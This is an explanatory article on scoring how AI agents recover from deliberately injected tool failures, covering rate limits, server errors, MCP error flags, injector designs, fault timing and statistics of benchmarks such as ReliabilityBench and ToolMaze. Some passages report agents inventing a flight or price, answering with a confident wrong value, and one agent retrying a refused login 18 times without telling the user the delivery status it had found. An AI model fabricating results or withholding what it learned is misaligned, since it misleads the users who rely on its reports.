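# Scoring how AI agents recover from injected tool failures

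## What does recovery-after-error scoring measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a flight search or a customer database, and reading the results. In recovery-after-error scoring, an evaluator deliberately makes one of those tools fail at a known point in the task and grades what the agent does next. The score measures whether the agent still completes the task, or at least stops and tells the user that it could not. This is narrower than what an ordinary benchmark measures, which is how often an agent completes a task when everything works.

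### The agent loop

The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, then stops. The software around the model, which evaluators call the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as more text. The model then runs again on the longer conversation and produces either another call or a final answer. *ChaosLLM*, which Iannillo presented at a 2025 software-reliability workshop, describes the loop as ending when the agent decides it has enough information and no further call is worth making.

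Tools return errors to an agent through the same channel as results. An ordinary program crashes when it meets an exception that no programmer wrote code to handle, but a language model receives a line of text about the failure and picks a next step. That line is usually the only information it has about what went wrong.

In an invented example, an agent must book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday for a passenger named Ana Reis. It has three tools, which search flights, hold a seat and confirm a booking, much like the travel tools in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark of agents under stress. The search returns three flights, at 212, 187 and 240 euros. The agent holds the one at 187, confirms it, and tells the user that the flight is booked. The evaluator can use an end-state check, which looks in the booking database for a confirmed reservation in the right name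 on the 187-euro flight, instead of trusting the agent's message. This is a clean run because the evaluator injected no tool failures.

### Rate limits, server errors and damaged data

Most tools that agents use are web services underneath, and a web server begins each response with a three-digit status code. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines code 429, which means that the caller has sent too many requests in a given time. Its example is a site that allows 50 requests an hour and attaches the header "Retry-After: 3600", which is an hour in seconds. The header can also carry a date (http.dev, *Retry-After*). Both the header and the code are optional. A server under heavy load may drop the connection instead, which makes a rate limit look to the agent like a network failure.

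Codes that begin with 5 indicate a fault on the server's side. *5xx Server Error* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines 500 as an unexpected condition that stopped the server from fulfilling the request. A 503 signals a temporary overload or maintenance and may include a Retry-After header. A gateway, which passes requests on to another server, returns 502 if it gets an invalid answer and 504 if it gets no answer in time. MDN's *502 Bad Gateway* adds that a gateway should pass on a valid error from the server behind it, so that the reason stays visible.

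An agent most needs to know whether a fault is transient or permanent. A transient fault clears, so the same call can succeed later. A permanent fault remains however often the agent retries, so the agent has to find another route or stop and report the failure. Fielding and colleagues recommend that servers explain which kind of fault occurred, but servers don't have to, and an agent that receives a 500 error with no explanation has to guess.

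Injected failures can also affect the payload, the data that a tool sends back. A payload can arrive cut off halfway. Its field names can change, say from "price" to "fare_total" after an update to the service, so that an agent looking for "price" finds nothing. The data can also be well formed but wrong. Lewandowska's *Beyond Success Rate* gives the example of a negative price, which a careful reader would catch. Iannillo's injector can make subtler changes that can't be detected from the format, such as shifting a number by a random offset or altering a single character.

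Evaluators distinguish explicit faults from silent ones. An explicit fault, such as a typical 429 rate-limit response, reaches the agent as an error. In a silent fault, such as a slightly altered fare, the call appears to succeed but its content or claimed effect is wrong. A truncated payload can be either. If the harness parses the data strictly, it will raise an exception, but if it pastes the text into the conversation, the agent has to notice that data is missing.

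### How a tool marks a failure

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, often sits between the web service and the model. An MCP server is a program that offers the tools, and a client inside the harness calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools page of the July 2026 specification, describes two ways to report a failure. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with the flag "isError" set to true and text explaining what went wrong. It covers failures of the service behind the tool, bad argument values and broken business rules. A protocol error is a separate kind of message for faults in the exchange itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist or a breakdown of the MCP server.

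The flag exists because clients should show execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. An earlier change to the specification moved bad arguments out of the protocol errors for the same purpose. Model Context Protocol illustrates this change with a flight-booking call for a date in the past. In the current version, such a call gets a flagged result with the text "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", along with the current date, which a model can use to correct the call.

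It is less clear whether the model ever sees a protocol error. The specification permits clients to pass these errors to the model, but Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a documentation page for the project's TypeScript software development kit, describes them as errors the model never sees. An evaluator who injects a server failure as a protocol error may therefore be testing the client software instead of the model.

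The same documentation advises tool authors to put a recovery hint in the error text, because the model has no other information about the failure. With a 429, the wait time is in a header of the web response, which goes to the MCP server. The model sees the wait time only if the tool's author copies it into the error text, for example as "retry after 30 seconds". So two agents that get the same 429 from the same airline can have quite different information about it.

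### The same booking with a 429

When the Lisbon booking is run again, the task, tools and flights are the same, but the evaluator makes the first search call return a 429 error with a note to retry after 30 seconds. This is an injected fault. The agent now has no flight list and can proceed in several ways.

| The agent's next step | What the booking database holds at the end |
|---|---|
| Retries at once | The right booking if the limit has already cleared; otherwise the agent faces a second 429 |
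| Waits 30 seconds and retries | The right booking, if the harness gives the agent some way to wait |
| Searches with another tool | A booking, and the right one if the second tool covers the same flights |
| Stops and reports the problem | No booking, and the user knows why |
| Repeats the failing call until the harness cuts it off | No booking, and perhaps no explanation |
| Invents a flight or a price | No booking or a wrong one, while the user thinks the job is done |

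An end-state check alone counts the last three rows as failures, although they differ greatly for a user. Reporting the failure is a poor choice when a 30-second wait would have fixed it, but the best one available when the search is down for the day. Inventing a result is bad in either case. Several competing formulas assign credit for these outcomes, and the choice of formula is a large part of why published recovery numbers differ.

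Most of these branches occur in real runs. Iannillo gave an agent five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill or calculating a body mass index, and broke its tools in five ways. The tests covered 225 runs across three OpenAI models (listed as gpt-4, gpt-4-mini and o3). When a tool was unreachable, the agent usually tried another plan, and 31 of 45 runs still ended with the right answer. In five runs, gpt-4-mini passed the raw exception text on to the user. In one run, gpt-4 received a garbled date and asked the user to try again. On a history question with the date tool unreachable, the agent sometimes answered as if the year were 2023, a mild form of the invention branch. Slightly altered values caused the most silent errors, with more than half of those 45 runs ending in a confident wrong answer. Loops are common enough that Lewandowska groups them with crashes and nonsensical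 output as a separate class of unrecoverable failure.

The experiment shows that the same failure leads to different behaviour from run to run and from model to model, which is what a recovery score is meant to measure. Its numbers are weak evidence about agents in late 2026, because all three models are old and the tasks were so easy that a model could often do them without any tool. Every fault also lasted for the whole run, so waiting and retrying could never help.

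### Completion rate, pass@1 and pass^k

The usual measure of an agent is its completion rate, the share of runs without injected failures in which it finishes the task. Benchmark papers mostly report this as pass@1. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts an agent benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, defines pass@1 as the mean success rate over independent trials.

An average of this kind doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, while a second agent has an even chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it, while the second agent can't be relied on for any task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of mean success rates in general,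 and adds that they count a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure.

To get at consistency, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure they named pass^k: the chance that all of k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. It is easy to confuse with the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can run the tests and keep whichever attempt works. A customer-service agent gets no such second draft. If an evaluator runs a task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

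pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of c. In words, it is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 runs and 6 successes, pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. Pass^2 is 15/28, about 54%. Pass^4 is 15/70, about 21%, and pass^8 is zero. Over the same 8 runs pass@2 would be 27/28, about 96%.

In now-dated results on τ-bench's retail tasks, gpt-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or roughly 2%. The actual figure was much higher, so gpt-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others seldom. *CAST* (August 2026), a study of how to train tool-calling agents, still used pass^k, and *SEATauBench* divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure how much of an agent's success holds up over repeated attempts.

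Neither number measures recovery, however. The tools in τ-bench are deterministic Python functions, and runs vary only because of what the simulated user and the agent write. An agent can get an error such as "Error: payment not found", but only by sending a bad argument. It could reach a pass^8 of 100% without ever encountering a rate limit. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from what they call fault robustness, the ability to get past timeouts and malformed responses with retries or fallbacks instead of abandoning the task.

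A recovery rate counts only exposed runs, meaning those in which the injected fault actually reached the agent. It is the share of those runs in which the agent responds to the fault in a way the scorer accepts. Iannillo's results show why exposure matters. When the injected fault made a tool hang, o3 still gave the right answer in 9 of 15 runs, against 3 of 15 for each of the other two models. In all of those correct runs, across all three models, the agent had never called the hanging tool, so o3's higher success rate does not show that it recovered better.

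### Where the method comes from

Testing a system by deliberately causing faults is much older than language models. Engineers were already injecting faults into hardware and software in 1990, and Gupta identifies this work as the foundation for the tests now run on agents. In the 2010s, Netflix applied the idea to its own production systems with the Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures to check that the service kept working. The practice became known as chaos engineering. Iannillo's framework takes half of its name from Chaos Monkey, the best-known of those programs.

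Chaos engineers usually disable virtual machines, containers or network links. Iannillo objects that faults at that level miss an agent's control flow, where the interesting event is a model reading a bad result and choosing its next call. Agent evaluators have therefore moved to injecting faults into individual tool calls. A cloud service recovers by running code written in advance and mostly responds the same way to the same fault, whereas an agent improvises its recovery and may respond differently next time. One run per fault is therefore very little evidence of how an agent recovers.

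## How is a controlled failure put into a tool call?

A tool call travels from the model to the tool and back through the harness, the tool's own function, and often an MCP connection and a web service. An evaluator can place an injector, a small program that intercepts calls and makes some of them fail, at any of these points. The injector's position determines which software can react to the failure before it reaches the model.

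### A wrapper around the tool function

The simplest injector wraps the function that the harness runs when the model asks for a tool. Iannillo's ChaosLLM does this with a Python decorator, which replaces a function with a modified version. The agent's prompts, memory and control loop don't change. To simulate an unreachable tool, the wrapper raises an exception instead of running the tool. It simulates a slow tool by pausing before the run, and a hang by never returning. To simulate a wrong answer, it runs the real tool and alters the result.

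Delays and hangs test the model much less than errors do. A model produces nothing while the harness waits for a tool, so a delay has no effect unless a time limit ends the wait. In Iannillo's tests, which allowed 60 seconds per run, all 45 runs with a slow tool ended correctly, while 28 of the 45 runs with a hanging tool hit the limit. To test how a model responds to a timeout, an evaluator has to send it a timeout error it can read.

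*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injects faults at the same level. Its tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose environments are Python objects that hold state, such as a file system or a trading account. Kraishan calls those objects directly instead of through the benchmark's harness, so every call passes through the injection code.

### A proxy on the MCP connection

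A wrapper depends on the agent framework it is used in. ChaosLLM, for example, works only with LangChain, a library for building agents. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, instead placed the injector on the MCP connection between the agent and the server. The agent connects to their MCP-Injector as if it were the MCP server, and MCP-Injector connects to the real server as a client, so neither the agent nor the server needs changing. They used it with three agent frameworks.

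The proxy can produce an explicit error without contacting the real server. To damage a result, it forwards the call and changes the response on the way back. It should return the error as a flagged tool result, since a protocol error may never reach the model.

### A recorded run with one response changed

Live tools can give different answers on different days. If the Lisbon flight search returns a new list in the run with the fault, an evaluator can't tell which of the two changed the agent's behaviour. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, deal with this by first recording a clean run, storing every tool response under the tool's name, the arguments and the call's position in the run. Their system then runs the agent again, answers matching calls from the store, and changes exactly one response. The developer can add a fix, such as an automatic retry, and run the agent a third time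 against the same fault.

The control is tightest up to the fault. Once the agent departs from the recorded path, for example by trying another search tool, the store has no matching response and the call goes to the live tool. Recovery often begins at this point. Mazumder and Lia therefore compare models on a bundled suite of 120 scenarios with fixed responses. When they reran 36 of the scenarios with the same cached responses, every pass or fail result was the same.

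### Faults in the model's own replies

AgentChaos, a Python package, instead works on the connection between the agent software and the language model. It patches the HTTP client that sends requests to the model's provider and alters the replies. In an example from its documentation, the model answers "The answer is 42." but the agent software receives a message about an HTTP 500 error.

This failure differs from a broken tool because it removes the agent's next step. After a failed flight search, the model can still read the error and choose what to do next. If the model's reply fails, the surrounding code has to call the model again or continue with damaged text. The test therefore depends heavily on retry code and on how the agent system passes work between its parts. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, also describes AgentChaos as modifying model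 responses, and lists Gupta's benchmark separately as a test of tool-using agents.

Half of the basic AgentChaos faults target the "tool call", which here means the model's request for a tool. They damage that request, for instance by cutting it short or garbling its characters, while the tool itself works normally.

The project tested five agent systems with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and measured how far pass@1 fell. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, MapCoder lost between 46 and 49 percentage points with every model. MapCoder runs a fixed pipeline of planner, coder and debugger, so one bad reply can spoil every later step. AutoGen, in which a coder and an executor take turns, lost 15 to 21 points.

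The project's website, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, concludes that architecture determines robustness. In its figures, MapCoder is the most fragile system with every model, but the order of the other three changes. MAD, a system in which agents debate, loses more than AutoGen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and less with GPT-5.2. The figures therefore don't support the website's other conclusion, that the ranking of systems is identical across all four models.

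Some tools cover both connections. AgentBreak, another open-source proxy, requires the user to name either the model or an MCP tool as the target of each fault, so the test's configuration at least records which one was targeted.

### The injector step by step

Injectors on the tool side follow much the same procedure wherever they sit. In simplified form, for a single fault:

```
status = "waiting"

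for each tool call:
    matched = the call fits the rule's tool and arguments
    if matched and status == "waiting" and trigger is met:
        status = "active"
    fire = matched and status == "active"

    if not fire:
        response = run the real tool
    else if the fault is an error:
        response = the prepared error text
    else:
        response = altered copy of the real tool's response

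    if fire and the fault lasts for one call:
        status = "finished"
    log the call, whether the fault fired, and the response
    return response to the agent
```

Matching on the tool's name is often enough for a search, but a call that changes data needs more precise matching. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault that blocks a change to an airline reservation while the tool still reports success. Its injector identifies the call by the reservation, the flight changes, the cabin and the payment method. A second attempt counts as the same request only if no other call has changed the affected data in between. Without that rule, checking the reservation later might reveal nothing about the blocked change. A run counts as triggered only if the fault took effect and the agent received the false report, which happened in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

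An injected error can replace the whole call or only its result, and the two methods leave the environment in different states. If the error replaces the call, the real tool never runs, so a failed "confirm booking" call leaves no booking behind. In a real timeout, however, the service can complete the booking and then fail to return a confirmation. To reproduce that case, an evaluator has to let the tool run and discard its response.

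The log has to record whether the fault fired, but whoever diagnoses the run should not always see that entry. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents a benchmark of 275 recorded runs for testing fault diagnosis, with the injection markers removed and the fault's type and location kept in a separate answer key. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) instead marks the affected operation as faulted in the trace itself. This is convenient for debugging, but a language model grading the trace would see the answer.

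### When the fault fires

The easiest trigger to build is a random chance on each call. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCE-Bench*, a set of scheduling and planning puzzles, reject every tool call with probability 0.1 or 0.3 and compare the results with runs that have no rejections. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance that a run of n calls contains at least one fault is

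1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one fault is about 41% for a five-call task and over 99% for a fifty-call task. The model that Yang and colleagues tested this way, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, averaged 156 steps per task across the benchmark. At one call per step, it would meet about 16 faults per task at the lower rate and 47 at the higher one. Its scores fell at both rates. These scores show how well the agent copes with an unreliable service over a long task, but not whether it recovered from any particular failure. Agents that make more calls also meet more faults, which complicates comparisons between models.

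Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, criticise earlier benchmarks, including Gupta's, for placing faults at random. They argue that this makes it hard to compare agents or measure how efficiently each finds another route.

Kraishan's trigger fires on the first eligible call once the task reaches a threshold step. The threshold is half the number of user turns in the task, rounded down, so a task with five turns has a threshold of step 2. This usually falls before the middle of the task, because a turn often contains more than one call. The median fault fired at step 3, while the median reference solution took 7 calls.

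An injector can also hold a fault until the agent calls a specific tool, which Kraishan needed for two faults, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The injector takes the tool's name from the benchmark's reference solution, on the assumption that the agent will need that tool too. Agents often used another approach or stopped before calling the tool, so these two faults fired in only 71% and 74% of their runs, compared with 99% for a timeout and 97% for a corrupted value, which could hit any tool. They also fired later, at a median of step 5 instead of step 2. Kraishan excluded the runs in which the fault never fired, so the scores for a missing tool cover only the runs in which the agent called it.

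Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, ToolMaze, avoids much of this problem. Many of its tasks offer groups of equivalent tools or routes, and the fault belongs to the group rather than to one tool. Suppose the Lisbon task had two search tools covering the same flights. A fault fixed to one of them would never reach an agent that started with the other. Under ToolMaze's activation rule, the fault attaches to whichever search tool the agent calls first, and the injector leaves the other one working. Every agent that searches therefore meets the failure and has an alternative. In the most complex tasks, which have several parallel branches, the rule applies to each branch separately.

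ToolMaze also keeps the text of the faulty response constant for each task and type of fault, so every model gets the same error. The rule can't expose an agent to the fault if the agent skips the whole group, as some agents skipped the hanging tool in Iannillo's tests.

### How long the fault lasts

Persistence determines whether a retry can work. Injectors differ widely in the options they offer, and they don't use the same names for them.

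| Source | Clears after one call | Comes and goes | Does not clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo | No | No | Lasts the whole run |
| Kraishan | Fires once | No | Unclear for a missing tool |
| Zhu and colleagues | Affects the first call only | No | Tool stays broken |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Fires on one call, then resets | Random bursts | Fires on every later matching call |
| AgentChaos (model replies) | Fires once | 30% chance per call, or first three calls | Every call fails |

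Kraishan's paper is inconsistent about the missing tool. It states that calls after the fault behave normally, but later says recovery is low because no retry can undo the fault. Anyone reusing the method should check the released code, because the right response to the fault depends on which statement is true.

Once MCP-Injector selects an intermittent fault, it keeps the fault active for a random number of calls, each of which fails with a set probability. The chance of dropping the fault is 0.3 per call, so a burst typically lasts about three calls. An agent that retries once might succeed, fail again, or succeed and then fail on its next request.

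All of these schedules depend on the number of calls and don't account for elapsed time. The 429 in the booking example specifies a 30-second wait, but if the fault clears after one call, an agent that retries immediately succeeds just like one that waits. To reward waiting, the injector would have to check how much time had passed.

### Seeds and repeatability

MCP-Injector draws its faults from a random sequence set by a seed, a starting number that makes the sequence repeatable. The same seed and the same series of tool calls produce the same faults. If one agent makes an extra call early on, it can use up a draw, and later faults may differ from those that another agent gets. An evaluator can avoid this by computing each draw from the task and step number instead of from a running sequence.

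*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares recovery strategies, such as plain retries and full replanning, on 100 tasks with matched fault schedules. The test's tools are deterministic, so differences in success come from the strategies. With a live model, seeding the injector doesn't remove the model's own randomness, and Iannillo and colleagues note that their full runs are not exactly repeatable because of it.

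### Testing the injector

An injector can have bugs, so Kraishan ran a self-test on every task before collecting any data. The test checks that clean runs contain no injected faults, that each fault fires exactly once and not before its target step, and that the same inputs give the same behaviour. For a corrupted value, it also checks that the value changes but keeps its type, and that the underlying environment is in the state a normal call would have left. Without the check on the environment, the agent might fail because the injector had damaged the database, and the evaluator would attribute the failure to the agent.

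The self-test had one known exception. In 2 of 374 runs, the real result was empty, so the injector had nothing to corrupt and returned a placeholder string. Passing the self-test also did not ensure that faults would reach live agents. The firing rate for missing tools, for example, was 71%.

A proxy might slow or disturb calls even when it injects nothing, so it needs a further check. Iannillo and colleagues ran each task without the proxy, with the proxy passing everything through unchanged, and with the proxy injecting faults. Across 18 statistical tests, they found no significant difference between the first two conditions, so the proxy itself is unlikely to explain the large drop in scores under faults.

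### What Strands Evals and ChaosLLM offer

Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents a ready-made module for injecting tool failures, part of Strands Evals, the evaluation library for the Strands agent framework. A developer adds a plugin to the agent and writes test cases that pair tool names with faults. The plugin runs just before and just after each tool call. Four faults cancel the call and return an error: a timeout, a network error, an execution error or a validation error. Three others let the tool run, then shorten text fields, remove fields or corrupt values in its output.

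A case can break several tools, but each tool can have only one fault per case. A helper function combines a list of tasks with a list of faults and can add a fault-free version of each task. With those versions included, two tasks and two faults give six cases. The Strands Agents documentation suggests raising the share of corrupted values from 0 to 100% in steps, to see whether the agent's success declines gradually or drops sharply at some point. Separate faults damage the model's output, and the documentation describes these as tests of the users and services that receive it.

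ChaosLLM is a smaller research prototype. The evaluator lists experiments in a text file, one per line, and the launcher runs each in a fresh Python process so nothing carries over from the previous run. It passes a fixed seed to every library that accepts one. Iannillo named temporary faults as a priority for later work, since most production incidents resolve on their own.

Strands Evals has a similar gap. Its documented tool faults have no setting for which call fails or when the tool recovers, so a developer who wants the temporary 429 from the booking example would have to add that logic. If the fault doesn't fire and the run has no failures, two of the three graders, which rate the agent's recovery strategy and how clearly it reports failures, give 0.5 out of 1. A mediocre recovery can get the same score, so Strands Agents advises users to read the grader's written reason to tell the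 two apart.

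## Which failures are injected, and what should an agent do after each?

The right response to a tool failure depends mostly on whether the agent can see the failure and whether the failure will clear. Zhu and colleagues built ToolMaze on these two distinctions, which give four kinds of fault. The table applies the four kinds to the flight search in the Lisbon booking.

| | Transient | Permanent |
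|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The first search returns a 503. Repeat the call. | Every search returns a 404. Use another search tool, or stop and report. |
| Silent | The first search returns a negative price. Notice it, then repeat the call. | Every search returns wrong prices. Notice it, then use another tool, or stop and report. |

The right response to a permanent fault depends on the task. A quarter of ToolMaze's 400 tasks offer a single route with no substitute tools, so an agent facing a permanent fault passes them by ending the task gracefully. In the other tasks, it has to find the alternative.

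Permanent faults can lower completion rates much more than transient ones, even when the error is obvious. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 70% of tasks in clean runs, 68% with an explicit transient fault and 35% with an explicit permanent one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77%, 49% and 27%, respectively. Silent faults lowered scores further because the agent first has to notice that a normal-looking result is wrong.

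Iannillo and colleagues add intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. They had GPT-4o classify 57,240 discussion threads from the public code repositories of MCP servers to find out how common each kind of fault is. Of the failures whose persistence was clear, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. These figures surely understate transient faults, since few people file a bug report about a rate limit that cleared in 30 seconds. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the mix as a stress test. Even so, a benchmark that injects only transient faults leaves out most of the failures users report.

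### The correct response to each fault

An agent can repeat the call, correct it, switch tools, or stop and report. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) say an agent should repeat the call after a transient error, correct it when the error identifies the bad value, and stop when it can't fix the problem. The status code is a first clue to whether repeating the call will help. According to *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026), a request that got a 5xx response may succeed if repeated, while one that got a 400 or 401 will fail again.

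| Fault | Usual type | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rate limit (an ordinary 429) | Explicit, transient | Wait as long as the error asks, then repeat the call |
| Hard rate limit (such as a suspended account) | Explicit, permanent | Switch to an equivalent tool, or stop and report |
| 503 | Explicit, usually transient | Repeat after a pause; if it keeps failing, switch or stop |
| Timeout | Explicit, of unknown duration | Repeat a read; before repeating a write, check whether it took effect |
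| Truncated payload | Any of the four | Repeat the call; if the cut stays, request less data at a time |
| Renamed parameter in the request | Explicit, permanent | Correct the call |
| Renamed field in the result | Often silent, permanent | Use the new field if its meaning is clear; otherwise stop and report |
| Removed tool | Explicit, permanent | Switch tools, or stop and report |
| Refused permission (403) | Explicit, permanent | Drop that call and tell the user what access is missing |

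Agents sometimes repeat refused calls. In one run in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, the task was only to look up an order's status. Grok 4.6 asked for a PIN that the lookup didn't need, and the simulated user made one up. Grok 4.6 sent this PIN to the login tool 18 times and got a 403 each time, until a 600-second limit ended the run. Between attempts, it looked up the order and learned that the package had been delivered, but it never told the user. "Stop" therefore applies to the refused call, and the agent should still finish any part of the task that doesn't depend on that call.

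Matching the response to the fault helps most when the agent has few recovery attempts. Suresh Babu and Agrawal built an orchestrator (a program that directs the agent's steps) that picks a recovery action based on the class of failure. With one recovery attempt allowed, it completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for plain retries and 88.2% for replanning from scratch. The comparison somewhat favours their method because they wrote both the faults and the rules for handling them.

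### Truncated payloads and renamed fields

Tools often return data as JSON, a text format that closes every list and object with a bracket. If a list of Lisbon flights stops after the first flight, the closing bracket is missing and a strict parser rejects the list. An agent that gets the raw text may instead book that first flight for 212 euros, without knowing that the 187-euro flight was cut off.

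Repeating a call that returned truncated output works only if the truncation was accidental. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how commercial AI search services read web pages. On pages of one and two megabytes, xAI's service used only the first half megabyte in every trial, without telling the user. A retry would return the same half megabyte, so the agent would need a way to request the rest separately.

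MCP-Injector can also change a value's type, for instance from text to a number. The result may still parse, but it no longer matches the tool's specified format. Format violations accounted for about 4% of the failures that Iannillo and colleagues mined, and 511 of those 584 cases were permanent. If that share of permanent failures is even roughly right, retrying is a poor default for malformed data.

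"Schema drift" is a change in a tool's field names or structure. Gupta injects it by altering the tool's result, and Kraishan by rejecting the request with an unknown-argument error, as if someone had renamed a parameter. But Kraishan's fault fires only once, so the tool accepts the old name on the next call. An agent can therefore get through by repeating the rejected call unchanged, which would fail every time after a real renaming. An agent that sensibly tries a new name would presumably be rejected again, this time by the tool itself. This may help explain why the fault had no clear effect on recovery in Kraishan's results. To test whether an agent can correct a call, the injector has to keep rejecting the old name, accept the new one, and give the new name in the error text or the tool's description.

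### Faults with no single right answer

After a timeout, the agent knows only that no answer came in time. It can safely retry a flight search, but Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that retrying a booking can duplicate it and not retrying can leave the task incomplete.

Woo and colleagues class some other errors as ambiguous, such as a missing file or a command that exits with an error code. Depending on the task, the agent may need to try a different path, run a different command, or report the error to the user. Their software adds advice to the other kinds of error but not to these. A 500 error with no explanation is ambiguous in the same way.

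When a tool returns a 503 with no stated wait time, an agent can reasonably retry once but not fifty times, and the right point to stop is unclear. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) sets a limit by giving each task a budget of steps, calls and retries, and ending the run if the agent exceeds its retries. If a scorer accepts only one response to an ambiguous fault, such as a timeout with no further details, the score partly depends on whether the agent guesses the same response as the evaluator. Evaluators can avoid this by accepting several responses or by adding a detail that makes one response right.

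### ReliabilityBench

Gupta's ReliabilityBench injects many of the faults in the table. It appeared in January 2026, although its title page is dated January 2025, and it tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which were already old by then. It has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and e-commerce. A run counts as a success if it passes an end-state check.

Gupta defined three fault profiles but ran only the medium one, which makes 17.5% of tool calls fail. Of these faults, 25% are timeouts, 25% are soft rate limits, 20% are truncated responses, 15% are schema drift, and 15% are out-of-date data. Hard rate limits appear only in the heavy profile, so the paper has no results for them.

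The experiment also compared two agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. A Reflexion agent does the same, but also critiques its failures in writing and uses the critique to revise its approach. Gupta ran each of the 20 tasks in three wordings, with and without faults, with both designs, and twice in each condition. That makes 20 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480 episodes, or runs, per model. Another 320 episodes tested the fault types separately, with 80 for each type, bringing the total across models to 1,280.

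In these separate tests, 98.75% of runs passed with timeouts only, 97.5% with truncated responses only, 96.25% with the mixture and 93.75% with rate limits only. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. In the main experiment, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, which Gupta takes as evidence that simpler agents recover better.

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference:

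| Claim | Successes | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits are harder than timeouts | 75 of 80 against 79 of 80 | 21% |
| ReAct recovers better than Reflexion | 38 of 47 against 35 of 52 | 17% |
| Rewording the task lowers success (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 141 of 160 against 155 of 160 | Under 1% |

The data support neither claim about faults. The first is based on only six failed runs, five with rate limits and one with timeouts, and six coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Gupta's suggestion that mixed faults partly cancel out has even weaker support, a difference of 77 successes to 75. ReAct's lead of 13.5 percentage points in recovery has a 95% interval from about −4 to +31, so ReAct may well be better, but these data can't establish it. The real uncertainty is greater because the test treats every run as independent, even though the same 20 tasks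 recur throughout.

If the true pass rates were 93.75% and 98.75%, an evaluator would need around 220 runs per fault type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Runs that never encounter a fault make the problem worse, because they still count towards the pass rates. In runs without faults, Gupta's ReAct agents averaged between 2.1 calls per scheduling task and 5.4 per travel task. With so few calls, a 17.5% failure rate would leave roughly 45% of runs without a fault.

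Some of the published numbers also don't fit the design. Gupta reports a pass rate of 87.5% for ReAct on travel tasks without faults, but five tasks in three wordings with two runs each make 30 runs, so that rate would mean 26.25 passes.

The effect of rewording is much better supported, and it agrees with results from other models. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of its agent reliability tests, reports that most models score near the maximum on robustness to faults but still vary widely in their sensitivity to prompt wording. ToolMaze's results for permanent faults are far below the maximum, so Princeton's high scores probably depend on which faults the evaluator chose.

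The label "rate limit" covers very different tests. Nearly 94% of Gupta's runs with rate limits passed, while Sigdel and Baral's three baseline agents passed none of their rate-limit tasks. Those baselines are fixed programs, not language models, so these results can't be used to compare ability. Sigdel and Baral attribute the zero to persistent limits that simple repairs can't get around. Their success checks are based on the final state and the number of successful calls, so they can give an agent little credit for stopping.

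### Do injected rate limits test waiting?

ReliabilityBench can't show whether agents struggle with back-off (waiting longer before each new retry), as Gupta suggests they do. Its injector draws a new random number for every call and has no clock, so an immediate retry has the same 82.5% chance of success as one made a minute later. Three calls in a row would all fail only about 0.5% of the time. Gupta's notes on the failed runs describe agents that abandoned the task after a rate-limit error, so the more likely problem is that agents give up too soon.

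Woo and colleagues found the same tendency in small open models. After a transient error, five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. A rate limit that clears on the next call can reveal this weakness. Like ToolMaze's transient faults and Kraishan's timeouts, though, it can't show whether an agent would have waited.

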